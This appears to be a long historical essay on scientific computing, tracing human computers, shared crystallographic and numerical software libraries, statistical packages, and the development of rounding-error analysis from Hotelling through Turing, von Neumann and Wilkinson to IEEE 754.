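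Allan and Leedham (2021), in *Scientific Computing in the Cavendish Laboratory and the pioneering women Computors*, went through hundreds of papers from 1949 to 1975. Women made up 57% of the references to operators and programmers in astronomy and 62% in crystallography, but only 4% and 13% of the authors. Part of the gap is explained by the custom of acknowledging computing work instead of giving authorship for it, which affected men too. Wheeler devised a fast Fourier transform for a 1962 survey of the northern sky, three years before Cooley and Tukey, and got only an acknowledgement. But Martin Ryle, who led the group, thanked Wheeler in his Nobel lecture and none of the women. The percentages also leave out anyone the papers never mentioned, including most of "the girls in the attic", who drew the contour maps.

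At Rothamsted, programming went to people other than the assistants, who were almost all women without degrees. Parolini finds that the assistants lost control of the calculations and went on to punch tape and handle the computer's output. They became "scientific clerks" who no longer needed to understand an analysis of variance. The chief programmers she names were all men, and none had been an assistant.

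Yet the computer did not put the assistants out of work. The department's staff lists show 4 assistants in 1938, 21 in 1954, when the Elliott 401 arrived, and 28 in 1965, when Rothamsted switched it off. These figures include a secretary. The department was also taking on more work in those years, so the lists can't show how many assistants it would have hired without a computer. Only five of the names on the 1954 list appear on the 1965 list, though some women may have stayed on under a married name.

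Vera Wiltsher, who joined in 1961 at about seventeen, remembered the job more warmly than the phrase "scientific clerks" suggests. She punched tape and ran it through a checking program. The computer's output was so basic that she also spent much of her time at a desk calculator, working out standard errors and conversion factors. A colleague double-checked everything. She was still doing calculations by hand on that machine when she left in 1967, thirteen years after the computer arrived.

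Education may explain some of the difference between the two places. The women from Oxford's Computing Laboratory interviewed for IMA's *Women's Stories from the Computer Room* were almost all mathematics graduates. Employers' needs also mattered. Rothamsted had graduate statisticians who wanted to program, while the Cavendish, Allan suspects, preferred its physics students to spend their time on experiments.

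### Handing over judgment

Cranswick divides the history of crystallographic computing into three periods. Before the 1940s, crystallographers did both the drudgery and the thinking. From the 1940s to the 1980s, they passed the drudgery to computers and generally kept the thinking. Since the 1980s, they have also left much of the scientific judgment to computers, from choosing crystals to validating structures. Cranswick argues that in practice this leaves the judgment to the people who wrote the programs.

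The boundaries are less clear than this. By 1970 MULTAN was making choices that had once needed an expert, and in 1945 Hodgkin was ready to leave refinement to professional computers, a term that could still mean people. But the general direction is clear, and it changes what Beevers's "direct control" means, because a crystallographer with a personal computer can run any calculation at any time without knowing how it works.

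Programming skill gained value and then lost some of it. Programmers of the Elliott 401 had to place each instruction on a spinning disk so that the next would come around at the right moment. By January 1955 Yates had a routine that did this automatically, and its programs ran at least as fast as an average programmer's and contained far fewer errors. Fortran, IBM's programming language of the mid-1950s, took a day or two to learn, while the code it replaced took several weeks. Its chief developer, John Backus, recalled that expert programmers had scorned the idea. Easier languages let more scientists program, and Watkin remembers, in a lecture published by the American Crystallographic Association (2012), that around 1967 every crystallographer could program a little. Fewer of them needed to as finished programs spread between laboratories.

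Cranswick warns that users understand few of the calculations they run every day, and that if people stop taking old programs apart and rebuilding them, the knowledge inside could become as inaccessible as the methods of the pyramid builders. Cranswick bases this on long experience, not a survey of users. British funders paid for a project called Age Concern to preserve the ideas in crystallographic programs whose developers were near retirement.

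Chemical knowledge, meanwhile, became more valuable. Watkin's group spent years trying to make its program CRYSTALS fully automatic, but the automation stopped whenever a crystal was disordered, meaning that molecules in different parts of it sit in different positions. By 1995 his colleague Richard Cooper had concluded that training chemists in crystallography was probably less work than building chemical knowledge into a program. In 2012 Watkin wrote that getting a reliable first structure was no longer a serious problem for small molecules, but that finishing any non-trivial structure still took an analyst's time and experience. The best service crystallographers he had known at Oxford were also first-class chemists.

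## What institutions did the fields build around shared programs?

A program could spread between laboratories only if somebody wrote it for outside users, tested it and answered their questions. Few people did this before about 1970, and most scientists used mathematical routines that they or a colleague had written. Cowell and Fosdick (1977), in *Mathematical Software Production*, describe how routines that specialists wrote for general use then began to replace the home-made ones. Their account is a report from Argonne National Laboratory, which ran one of the main projects, so it is well informed about costs and probably favorable to general-use routines.

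### Numerical analysis as a profession

Two government laboratories gave numerical analysts an early home. The US National Bureau of Standards opened an Institute for Numerical Analysis in Los Angeles in the late 1940s, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) had a new Mathematics Division by 1946. James Wilkinson joined NPL that year. In *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst*, Wilkinson (1970) recalled that the section for high-speed computing then consisted of Alan Turing and himself, and that he was supposed to spend half his time with the group that used desk machines.

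Some of NPL's human computers kept making decisions about the calculations for longer than Rothamsted's assistants did. Gwen Peters joined in 1949, aged nineteen, to work at a desk machine, and later operated the Pilot ACE, the laboratory's first electronic computer. *James Hardy Wilkinson* (Hammarling, 2019) quotes Wilkinson admiring young women with only school mathematics who decided, while a calculation ran, how to make it converge faster.

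The field soon had its own professors and conferences. Leslie Fox, an NPL colleague, became professor of numerical analysis at Oxford in 1957 and founded the university's Computing Laboratory. In 1961 Alston Householder started a series of meetings on matrix computation in Gatlinburg, Tennessee.

Yet in his 1970 lecture for the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, Wilkinson described numerical analysts as losing confidence in their profession. Mathematics departments were turning toward abstraction. Computer scientists, whose problems were all new, found a subject with three centuries of history a little old-fashioned. Numerical analysts had filled the editorial boards of the first computing journals, but the conference where Wilkinson spoke had nothing on numerical analysis in its program. He thought that only the subject's name was recent and that nobody had used it before the 1950s,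 though the Bureau had already used it in the name of its institute.

Wilkinson considered the gloom unjustified, since researchers had replaced nearly all the 1950 textbook methods for one major class of matrix problem. He worried more that the new methods were not reaching the people who needed them. Specialists had put too little effort into writing well-tested, well-documented programs, which he called a "social duty". They also worked apart from statisticians, who did matrix calculations every day. He had recently seen a well-known statistician's draft on one such calculation, and it did not mention the best algorithm.

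### Publishing and reviewing code

People had shared programs since the first computers. In 1951 Maurice Wilkes, David Wheeler and Stanley Gill published the subroutine library of Cambridge's EDSAC as a book. Wheeler and Gill then spent long periods at the University of Illinois and wrote much of the library for its computer, the ILLIAC. Several other institutions, including Iowa State, built machines with the same instruction code, so the ILLIAC programs ran there too.

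This worked because the machines were alike and the programmers were good. SHARE, a group of IBM customers, accepted programs from anyone who offered them, and the programs varied so much in quality that users came to distrust the whole library. Cowell and Fosdick concluded that nobody could build a reliable collection that way.

Journals offered more control. From 1960 *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society, printed short programs and invited readers to send in "certifications", reports that they had tried a program and it worked. According to Boisvert (2000), in *Mathematical Software*, the mathematician John Rice organized a symposium at Purdue University in 1970 and then pressed for a journal on mathematical software. *ACM Transactions on Mathematical Software* appeared in 1975. Its referees reviewed the code as well as the article, and readers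 could order the programs on magnetic tape.

Cowell and Fosdick doubted this was enough. Referees were unpaid, and few were willing to take the time a thorough check required. Editors also had limited control over authors' programming style. In the first year and a half of the tape service, readers placed 44 orders for the 18 algorithms published. The count leaves out copies passed between colleagues, but it suggests that most readers used the journal for ideas.

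### Building a library

EISPACK, a set of programs for finding eigenvalues, became the model for tested software libraries. An eigenvalue measures how much a matrix stretches certain vectors. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), so 3 is one of its eigenvalues. Engineers use eigenvalues to predict vibration, such as the flutter of an aircraft wing.

Wilkinson and Christian Reinsch had collected the best eigenvalue methods, written in the programming language Algol, in a 1971 handbook. A team from Argonne, Stanford and the University of Texas translated them into Fortran, which more scientists used. The team named the project NATS after its funder and members (NSF, Argonne, Texas, Stanford), but soon said the letters stood for National Activity to Test Software, as MathWorks' *EISPACK, Matrix Eigensystem Routines* recounts.

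The project's purpose was to test the programs. The team sent them to about two dozen computer centers, which ran the supplied tests and then let local scientists use the routines on real problems. If the results were satisfactory, the team "certified" the code. This meant that the code had performed well in extensive tests, though nobody had proved it correct, and that its developers would investigate reports of errors. Certification covered only the listed computer systems and copies obtained through the official channel.

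The two releases of EISPACK cost $528,000 and $371,000. By 1977 about 450 computer installations had a copy, so the average cost was roughly $2,000 per installation, far less than any of them would have spent on equivalent work. But Cowell and Fosdick thought American agencies would never concentrate enough money to build a whole library to EISPACK's standard.

The Numerical Algorithms Group (NAG), which British universities started in 1970, was one of two other groups that aimed for breadth. It asked an expert in each area to choose the methods and write the routines. A second expert then reviewed them, the central office checked them against its programming standards, and others adapted them to each make of computer. By 1976 NAG had over 300 routines, 22 full-time staff and about 120 part-time and volunteer helpers. The work had cost just over £1 million, and Cowell and Fosdick estimated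 that it would have cost three and a half times as much in the United States.

IMSL, a company in Houston, leased its library to customers. It spent about $2,000 on the first version of each routine and earned $3.75 per customer per year from it, so each routine needed more than 500 customer-years of subscriptions to pay for itself. IMSL first made a profit in 1976, when it had 430 subscribers.

Cowell and Fosdick expected companies to take over most of this work, and they were partly right. MATLAB became a very successful commercial product. It grew out of EISPACK and its successor for linear equations, LINPACK, according to MathWorks' *LINPACK, Linear Equation Package* (2018). But public money also paid for LAPACK, the major free package that followed in 1992. By then, programs were much easier to get. In 1985 Jack Dongarra and Eric Grosse had set up netlib, a service that automatically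 returned programs to anyone who sent the right email. Before that, a scientist had to find the author, ask for a tape and work out its format.

### What users no longer had to know

Without a library of shared programs, a chemist with a hundred linear equations to solve had to choose an order of elimination that kept rounding errors small, a problem numerical analysts had only recently understood. The program also had to handle numbers too large for the machine to store, and it might need rewriting when the laboratory changed computers.

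With LINPACK, the chemist's program passes the table of coefficients to a routine and gets back an answer. The chemist still has to set up the right equations and pay attention to any warning the routine returns. LINPACK calls a separate set of small routines for the simplest steps, such as adding two columns of numbers, and computer manufacturers tuned these for their own machines. The chemist, LINPACK's developers and the manufacturers could each do their part without understanding the whole calculation.

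Cowell and Fosdick saw no real alternative to shared programs, because computers had made it practical to tackle problems that chemists and engineers could not be expected to know how to solve well. They wrote that for some difficult problems in data analysis and differential equations, an expert's program found an answer where a crude one found none.

Shared libraries made results less independent. When two laboratories each wrote a program and got the same answer, the agreement was some evidence that the answer was right, much as it was when two human computers worked separately. If both laboratories call the same EISPACK routine, they will share any error in it. A library therefore concentrates the risk in a few pieces of code, but it also gives specialists a reason to test that code far more thoroughly.

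### Statistical packages

Users of a subroutine library still had to write a program around it, while users of a statistical package, a ready-made program for standard analyses, only had to supply the data and some short instructions. A sociologist could get a table of how people voted at each level of income by writing one line that named the two variables. The main packages came from places with their own data to analyze.

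| Package | Where it began | First users | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMD | University of California, Los Angeles, about 1961 | Medical researchers | BMDP, with easier instructions, followed in 1975 |
| SPSS | Stanford University, 1968 | Social scientists | Became a company in 1975 |
| SAS | North Carolina State University, from 1966 | Agricultural researchers | Became a company in 1976 |
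| Genstat | Rothamsted, about 1970 | Agricultural researchers | NAG later distributed it |

John Nelder, who succeeded Yates at Rothamsted in 1968, led the work on Genstat. The design of languages for controlling statistical packages also became a research subject. Nelder's *Present position and potential developments* (1984) discussed these languages and how packages should store statistical data, as well as the algorithms.

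Packages spread statistical methods further than EISPACK spread matrix methods, because users did not have to program. But people who could not write a regression program were also less able to notice errors in one, and some early programs had errors. The separation Wilkinson complained of made such errors more likely, since the people writing packages often did not know the safest ways to do the matrix calculations.

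### Crystallography's lists and schools

Crystallographers began by listing their programs. The first *World List of Crystallographic Computer Programs*, in 1962, had 577 entries, but *Busting out of crystallography's Sisyphean prison* classes 545 of them as specific to one machine or otherwise outside the standard languages. By 1973 the list had 243 programs, 189 of them in Fortran. Some of that change is due to how programs were listed, because the third edition discouraged machine-specific entries and earlier editions may have labeled some Fortran programs as IBM ones.

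Laboratories often modified the programs they borrowed. Watkin recalls that a laboratory using ORFLS, a 1962 refinement program, often had to write small subroutines for special cases. Papers from the 1960s cite one crystallographer's program "as modified by" another. The ORFLS developers sent out 395 copies on request, but 3,035 papers had cited the program by 1982. Many users must therefore have got it from someone else. Two papers that name the same program may report results from different versions of its code.

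Crystallographers also taught one another how the programs worked. After conferences on computing in 1950 and 1960, the International Union of Crystallography ran computing schools from 1969 to 1996. Speakers explained algorithms in detail, including some that the journals never described. Watkin thinks the schools peaked in 1978 at Twente in the Netherlands, when most X-ray laboratories had recently been writing their own software.

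By then MULTAN, the phase-finding program, and SHELX were making much of that effort unnecessary. SHELX, by George Sheldrick of Cambridge, could process the data, solve the structure, refine it and print the tables. It used sensible defaults for anything the user left out, and Sheldrick held that an experienced user should not normally need the manual. Cranswick credits automatic programs like these with letting non-experts solve structures, and considers this the achievement behind Hauptman and Karle's Nobel Prize.

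An exercise at a later school, in Siena in 2005, shows how far the knowledge had moved into shared code. Sheldrick asked participants to sort 389,596 measured beams and merge those that the crystal's symmetry made equivalent. His own Fortran solution took three pages, and another participant's Java version took twelve. Ralf Grosse-Kunstleve, sitting in the audience, wrote a one-page solution in half an hour by calling a crystallographic library he had helped build. His program did not do exactly what the exercise asked, and anyone checking it would have had to read the library as well.

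Watkin suggests a simpler test, removing certain weak beams from a data file and writing the rest to a new file. He believes crystallography students can no longer do this themselves, though that is only a teacher's impression.

### Who looks after the program?

Watkin cites an estimate that maintenance makes up 75% of the lifetime cost of a computer system. This helps explain why Xtal, a large crystallographic system, has almost disappeared, even though several editors managed it carefully and documented it in a 400-page reference manual. SHELX became the standard, although it had little documentation and one person wrote it for decades.

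Watkin's explanation is that Xtal was complicated to install, offered every possible option and kept changing, whereas SHELX came as a single file that was easy to compile, did a limited number of things and appeared in definitive editions. He finds that the programs that lasted were generally written by one person with a secure research post. Thousands of users then depend on knowledge that can leave with the author. Cranswick recommends open-source licenses because a scientist on a temporary contract can otherwise lose the right to continue their work after changing jobs.

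Credit for such work was uneven. In the early 1950s people tended to treat devising an algorithm as intellectual work and coding it as clerical, a distinction that Cowell and Fosdick called an anachronism by 1977. Funding bodies still regarded mathematical software as a less respectable subject than theory. But people who built the best-known programs could do very well. Dongarra, who began with a student internship on EISPACK at Argonne (interview, Computer History Museum, 2005), won the 2021 Turing Award. In 2008 Sheldrick published a short history of SHELX that users could cite, and so many did that the journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its recent papers, rose from about 2 to about 50 in a year. People who wrote less famous programs, or only maintained them, had no comparable reward.

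### Two databases

Crystallographers also pooled their results. In 1965 Olga Kennard started the Cambridge Structural Database for small molecules containing carbon. Until then, a chemist who wanted the usual length of a particular bond had to find the papers and copy out the numbers. With the atomic positions in one computer file, a researcher could compare hundreds of examples. In 1987 Kennard and colleagues published tables of typical bond lengths from the database. The tables gave crystallographers a standard for judging whether a new structure looked odd, and later checking programs used such comparisons. The database passed one million structures in 2019.

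The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory, under the crystallographer Walter Hamilton and in cooperation with Kennard's center. It began with seven structures. Deposition was voluntary, and some protein crystallographers withheld their coordinates, partly because a structure could take years to solve and they wanted to study it before their competitors did. By 1990 the bank held only about 500 structures. It grew much faster afterward, as methods improved and journals and funders began to insist on deposition.

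## How did numerical analysts learn to trust results they could not recompute by hand?

By the 1970s, scientists who used EISPACK or LINPACK routines were accepting answers that nobody could check by hand. Numerical analysts could defend those answers because they had spent about twenty years working out how much error rounding causes in a long calculation. In the 1940s, many mathematicians had expected rounding errors to grow so large that elimination, the standard way of solving linear equations, would fail on the new machines.

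### Why rounding looked so dangerous

A machine that keeps ten figures stores 2/3 as 0.6666666667, which is slightly too large. Multiplying two ten-figure numbers gives up to twenty figures, so the machine has to round each product too. Von Neumann and Goldstine (1947), in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order*, expected a typical problem on the fast machines then being planned to take about ten million multiplications. They noted that rounding adds a new error at almost every step, unlike a faulty measurement, which enters a calculation once. Rounding would therefore matter most on the fastest machines.

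Elimination shows how such errors might build up. Dopico (2012), in *Alan Turing and the origins of modern Gaussian elimination*, works through this system:

```
 2a +  3b −   c +   d =   9
−4a −  9b +  3c +  2d = −15
 6a + 21b −  3c − 11d =  23
 2a −  3b − 27c −  3d = −37
```

Removing a, then b, then c from the equations below leaves:

```
2a + 3b − c +  d = 9
   − 3b + c + 4d = 3
         4c + 2d = 8
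              2d = 4
```

So d = 2, and working upward gives c = 1, b = 2 and a = 1. These numbers happen to be whole, but with ordinary data nearly all of them would need rounding. The coefficient of d in the last equation starts as −3 and becomes −4, then −12, then 2. Each value depends on the one before, so an error in the first stage carries through to the end.

In 1943 the statistician Harold Hotelling calculated how much rounding errors could grow when solving linear equations by elimination. A rough version of the argument is that each new coefficient is computed from four old ones, by multiplying two, dividing by a third and subtracting the result from the fourth. If each of the four has an error of some small size, and none is much larger than 1 or the divisor much smaller, the new coefficient's error can be about four times as large. Solving n equations takes n − 1 stages, so the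 error can grow by a factor of 4ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 17 billion for 18 equations. Someone working to ten decimals could end up with an error of almost 1, which would leave no correct figures in an answer of ordinary size.

Hotelling warned against relying on elimination for large systems and recommended methods that start from an approximate answer and keep improving it. Other researchers also looked for replacements, most of which took considerably more work. Wilkinson recalled that the pessimism was at its height when he joined NPL, and that "it was the more distinguished mathematicians who were most pessimistic".

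### Twelve equations, then eighteen

Wilkinson had already met a puzzling result during the war, when he was asked to solve twelve linear equations on a desk machine at Britain's Armament Research Department. He used elimination and kept ten figures. The numbers shrank as he went, and the remaining coefficient in the last equation began with four zeros after the decimal point, which left about six meaningful figures. He therefore expected at most six correct figures in the answer, but he worked to ten anyway because people make fewer blunders when they stick to a routine. When he put his answer back into the original equations, all twelve came out right to ten figures.

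Some time after Wilkinson joined the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a system of 18 equations arrived there. The staff discussed it for a while, then decided to stop theorizing and solve it. Wilkinson, Leslie Fox, Charles Goodwin and Alan Turing did the work by hand. At each stage they divided by the largest coefficient left anywhere in the system, a precaution called complete pivoting. Turing was convinced that the attempt would fail.

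The last coefficient was again small, about 0.0001, and the answer again satisfied the original equations to ten decimals. The four then used the tiny remaining mismatches to calculate a correction, which showed that their first answer had been right to almost six figures, although by Hotelling's estimate it might have had no correct figures.

Two hand calculations could not prove much about systems of a hundred equations, but they raised the question of how an answer with only six correct figures could satisfy the equations to ten figures.

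### Sensitive problems and the condition number

A much smaller system has the same property:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. Changing the last number from 2.0001 to 2.0002 changes the solution to x = 0, y = 2. Anyone can confirm without rounding that both answers are exact. On a graph the two equations are nearly parallel lines, so a tiny shift in one moves their crossing point a long way.

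If the last number came from a measurement accurate only to 0.0001, no program can tell from the data whether the solution is (1, 1) or (0, 2). The example also answers the question about the 18 equations by showing that an answer can satisfy equations almost perfectly and still be far from the true solution. Putting the wrong answer (0, 2) into the original pair gives 2 and 2.0002 instead of 2 and 2.0001.

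The condition number measures this sensitivity. For this pair, the formulas for the solution are

x = 10,001p − 10,000q
y = −10,000p + 10,000q

where p and q are the two right-hand sides. Raising q by 0.0001 therefore lowers x by 1 and raises y by 1. To get the condition number, we take the table of coefficients in the original equations, ignore minus signs, and add up each row. The larger total is 2.0001. We do the same with the table of coefficients in the solution formulas, called the inverse matrix, and the larger total is 20,001. Multiplying the two totals gives about 40,000. In symbols, the condition number is ‖A‖ × ‖A⁻¹‖, where A is the table of coefficients and the double bars mean the largest row total.

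A small percentage change in the right-hand sides can cause a percentage change up to 40,000 times larger in the solution. Changing 2.0001 to 2.0002 is a 0.005% change, so the solution could have moved by up to 200%, and it moved by 100%.

The name comes from Turing's *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* (1948). Turing observed that people were already calling equations "ill-conditioned", sometimes merely as a term of abuse, and gave the phrase a numerical meaning, using slightly different measures of a matrix's size from the one above. Turing also found that matrices filled with random numbers are only slightly ill-conditioned, but warned that practical problems often produce much worse ones. The paper's example is fitting a curved surface to 25 measurements from one small region, which produces equations that are very much alike, as the two above are.

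### The first proofs

Von Neumann and Goldstine were the first to prove that elimination could be safe on a large scale. They were planning a computer in Princeton and wanted to know how large a problem it could handle. The table compares the number of extra figures that Hotelling's argument requires with the number that von Neumann and Goldstine expected a user to lose when inverting a matrix, which takes more work than solving one set of equations.

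| Equations | Extra figures by Hotelling's argument | Figures usually lost, by von Neumann and Goldstine |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 150 | 90 | 12 |

The difference comes from how fast the error grows. In their estimate, it grows as the fourth power of the number of equations, so doubling that number requires little more than one extra decimal digit. In Hotelling's, each additional equation multiplies the error by four.

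The figures in the table hold only "usually" because the bounds, though rigorous, depended on a quantity equivalent to the condition number, which nobody knows in advance. To get typical figures, they assumed that matrices resemble random ones and allowed a safety margin. Turing's remark about practical problems suggests that this assumption was optimistic.

They also could not find a satisfactory bound for elimination in general. Their proof covered positive definite matrices, which include those in the normal equations of regression. For any other matrix they first converted the problem into that form, which squares the condition number, so a system with a condition number of 40,000 behaves like one with a condition number of 1.6 billion.

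Turing studied elimination for all matrices and concluded that Hotelling's error estimate was "far too pessimistic" in all normal cases. He gave Fox's hand calculations at NPL, in which errors had not built up exponentially, as the main reason for starting the work. He also acknowledged that von Neumann had described similar results to him in Princeton in January 1947.

Dopico finds a weakness in Turing's proof, which assumes that the error in each new coefficient stays below some fixed amount without explaining how to ensure this. A real machine keeps a fixed number of significant figures, so its rounding errors grow when the numbers do. Turing's conclusion has held up, but his proof left out growth in the numbers, the one thing that can make elimination fail on a well-behaved problem.

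### Wilkinson's backward argument

In 1961 Wilkinson supplied the missing part by asking a different question about the error. Suppose we solve 3x + y = 10 and x + 2y = 10, keeping only three significant figures at each step. The exact solution is x = 2, y = 4. To remove x from the second equation, we subtract one third of the first, with one third rounded to 0.333. The new coefficient of y is 2 − 0.333 = 1.667, which rounds to 1.67, and the right-hand side is 10 − 3.33 = 6.67. Dividing gives y = 3.99.

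Wilkinson looked for the equations that the rounded steps would solve exactly, instead of taking the more obvious approach of comparing 3.99 with the true value, 4, and trying to follow each error forward. Adding 0.333 times the first equation back to 1.67y = 6.67 gives 0.999x + 2.003y = 10. So rounding during the elimination had the same effect as changing the coefficients 1 and 2 to 0.999 and 2.003 and then working without rounding.

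The general argument goes as follows:

1. Each time a machine adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides, its result is the exact one multiplied by (1 + δ), where δ is no larger than a known limit u. In double precision, the usual format for scientific work today, u is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.
2. At each stage of elimination, treat the rounding error in a new coefficient as a small change to the original coefficient, followed by exact arithmetic.
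3. Each coefficient changes at most n − 1 times, so it collects at most n − 1 of these small errors. They add up, but they do not multiply one another as they did in Hotelling's argument, because the later stages work exactly on the altered coefficients.
4. Treat the final steps, which work back up through the unknowns, in the same way.
5. The computed answer is therefore the exact answer to a slightly different set of equations.

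The backward error is the size of the smallest such difference. Wilkinson proved that for elimination with the usual row exchanges, this error is at most about 3n³uρ, relative to the original coefficients. The growth factor ρ is the largest number that appears during the elimination divided by the largest number in the original equations.

This leads to a rule that numerical analysts still use. The forward error, meaning the relative difference between the computed answer and the true one, is at most about the condition number times the backward error. In double precision, a good program has a backward error of around 10⁻¹⁶. For the nearly parallel equations above, multiplying this by the condition number of 40,000 gives a forward error of at most about 4 × 10⁻¹², so roughly eleven figures are correct if the coefficients are exact.

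The rule also separates the problem's contribution to the error, measured by the condition number, from the method's, measured by the backward error. Higham (2023), in *Wilkinson's Rounding Errors Book Reprinted by SIAM*, singles out this distinction as a notable feature of Wilkinson's 1963 book.

### When the method is at fault

In the opposite case, the condition number is small but the method is bad. Take 0.0001x + y = 1 and x + y = 2. The solution is very close to x = 1, y = 1, and the condition number is only about 4. Suppose we again keep three figures and use the first equation to remove x from the second. Subtracting 10,000 times the first equation gives −9,999y = −9,998. Both numbers round to −10,000, so y = 1, and the first equation then gives x = 0.

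Rounding the new coefficient of y to 10,000 has erased the second equation's original coefficient of 1. The growth factor here is about 10,000. If we swap the two equations first, we subtract only 0.0001 times x + y = 2 from the other equation, and three-figure arithmetic gives x = 1, y = 1.

Programs therefore look down the column at each stage and move the largest coefficient to the top, a method called partial pivoting that people were already using in the 1940s. It keeps every multiplier at 1 or below, so the numbers can at most double at each stage. In 1954 Wilkinson showed that they can double every time, using a matrix with 1s on its diagonal and in its last column, −1s below the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. With four equations, the last column grows from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. With 54 or more equations, the bound on the error in double precision is too large to be useful.

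Hotelling was right that the error can grow exponentially, but the matrices that cause this hardly ever occur in practice, and elimination with partial pivoting became the standard method. Nobody had fully explained why these matrices are so rare by 2012, when Dopico called the question one of the major unsolved problems in numerical analysis. Methods with a complete guarantee existed, but they took more computation. Numerical analysts accepted partial pivoting largely because it had worked for decades.

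### Checking an answer after the fact

Wilkinson's route from the 18 equations to this theory was indirect. According to Hammarling and Higham, he first used the backward argument in the early 1950s, for small programs that dealt with polynomials, and did not see that it applied more widely. He later wrote that trying it on elimination "did not occur to me for one moment".

Wilkinson's work on eigenvalues changed this. NPL's Pilot ACE had so little memory that he had to find eigenvalues one at a time, removing each from the matrix before looking for the next. Most experts thought this was highly unstable. He checked each result by multiplying the original matrix by the computed eigenvector and comparing the product with the eigenvalue times the eigenvector. Even after many removals, the difference, called the residual, was remarkably small. He then realized that subtracting a tiny matrix,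 built from the residual and the eigenvector, gave a nearby matrix for which his result was exact.

Users can check a computed solution to a system of linear equations without any theory about growth factors and without knowing how the program found it. The backward error of any proposed answer equals the largest mismatch in the equations, divided by the product of the size of the coefficients and the size of the answer. Anyone can measure it by substituting the answer back into the equations, as Wilkinson did at his desk machine. With 1,000 equations, elimination takes about 667 million operations, while the substitution takes about two million.

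A small residual does not guarantee an accurate answer. In Dopico's example, a system of three equations with a known solution and a condition number of about 10²², MATLAB's answer had a relative error of 100%, even though its backward error was about 10⁻¹⁶. A careful user also needs the condition number, which LINPACK could estimate along with the answer.

Backward error is easiest to accept when the data are uncertain. If an engineer knows the loads on a bridge to three figures, an answer that is exact for loads differing in the sixteenth figure is as good as the data allow. It is less helpful when the data are exact, or when a program calculates several results from the same data, because each result may be exact for a slightly different version of the data. According to a manual for HP's 15C calculator, the only virtue of backward error analysis is that users don't have to know what happens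 inside the machine.

### Who thought of it first?

Numerical analysts disagree about how much of this was Wilkinson's idea. Grcar's *Birthday of Modern Numerical Analysis* (1997) credits von Neumann with founding the subject and complains that Wilkinson's 1971 lecture on error analysis took passages of the 1947 paper out of context. In Grcar's view, the improvements Wilkinson suggested were obvious, but they left readers thinking that the paper was flawed and that von Neumann had not understood the backward interpretation.

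The 1947 paper supports Grcar on that last point. Von Neumann and Goldstine wrote that, for numerical work, an approximate inverse of a matrix is best understood as the exact inverse of a nearby matrix. They also bounded the difference between a positive definite matrix and the product of the factors that elimination computes from it, which is effectively a backward error bound, though they didn't call it that. Dopico replies that the interpretation comes on page 71 of a 79-page paper and that von Neumann and Goldstine did not see how important it was. Turing's paper similarly compares most of the rounding error in one method to an error in the original matrix, and doesn't develop the idea either.

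Sources disagree about whom Wilkinson credited with the first backward error analysis. Dopico reports that he credited Wallace Givens, who wrote an unpublished report on eigenvalues in 1954. Hammarling and Higham report that he credited von Neumann and Goldstine, and also praised Givens.

In the slides for a talk, *John von Neumann's Analysis of Gaussian Elimination*, Grcar credits the 1947 paper with the concept of backward error and Givens with inventing the analysis. That leaves Wilkinson credit for the proof for elimination in general and for making the idea a tool that others used routinely, and Dopico and Hammarling also credit him with the latter. Grcar's stronger objection is that Wilkinson's general bound includes a growth factor that can double with each additional equation, while von Neumann's bound for positive definite matrices grows slowly. In 1997 Grcar therefore considered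 von Neumann's bound the only acceptable advance guarantee for elimination.

The condition number has a similar history. Von Neumann and Goldstine used it before Turing and called it a "figure of merit", and others had published measures of sensitivity by 1942. Dopico still credits Turing with the concept, because Turing explained how it relates errors in the data to errors in the solution.

### Making machines round alike

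Step 1 of Wilkinson's argument depends on the machine rounding each result properly, and for decades many machines did not. A three-figure machine subtracting 0.999 from 1.00, for example, might drop the last 9 to line up the decimal points and calculate 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is ten times the correct answer. Some real computers did the binary equivalent. Machines also differed in how many figures they kept and in what they did when a number became too large to store.

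*Historical Perspective and Further Reading*, a textbook chapter on computer arithmetic, says that for about twenty years nobody complained much, because people regarded working around these quirks as part of a programmer's skill. Stable matrix programs also depended on good arithmetic in fewer places than most people supposed. But the differences between machines made work for everyone who moved programs from one to another, as NAG did. In his 1970 lecture Wilkinson asked, "Need the arithmetic be so bad!" His old desk machine had added up products exactly, to twenty figures, and most computers did worse. He blamed numerical analysts for no longer helping to design the hardware, but saw hope in the work of William Kahan.

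Kahan became the main designer of IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 1985. Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits and a scale, as in 6.02 × 10²³. The standard defined the formats, so a double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits on every machine that follows it. It also required the result of each addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to be the exact result, correctly rounded. Step 1, which had been an assumption about well-designed machines, became a specification that manufacturers could test. Special codes marked results such as 0/0, so a program could continue without mistaking them for ordinary numbers.

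Two machines that follow the standard get identical results if they do the same basic operations on the same numbers in the same order. Changing the order can change the result. In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁶, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A compiler may reorder a sum to make it run faster. Some processors also kept extra digits in intermediate results, and the 1985 standard did not cover functions such as sine. Two correct programs can therefore differ in their last digits, and on an ill-conditioned problem they can differ in the first.

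The standard gave users another check by requiring machines to offer rounding upward and rounding downward as alternatives to the usual rounding to the nearest number. Interval arithmetic relies on these modes to calculate upper and lower limits for every result. A user can also run the same program in each mode. If the answers differ widely, rounding is probably affecting them. Agreement is reassuring but does not prove that the answer is accurate.

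### What the theory leaves out

Wilkinson's theorem covers one kind of error. Von Neumann and Goldstine had listed four:

- errors in the theory that the equations express
- errors in the measurements
- errors from replacing a smooth process with a finite number of steps
- rounding errors

They left the first to the science that the problem came from. They wrote that a mathematical formulation represents only a theory of some part of reality, "and not reality itself".

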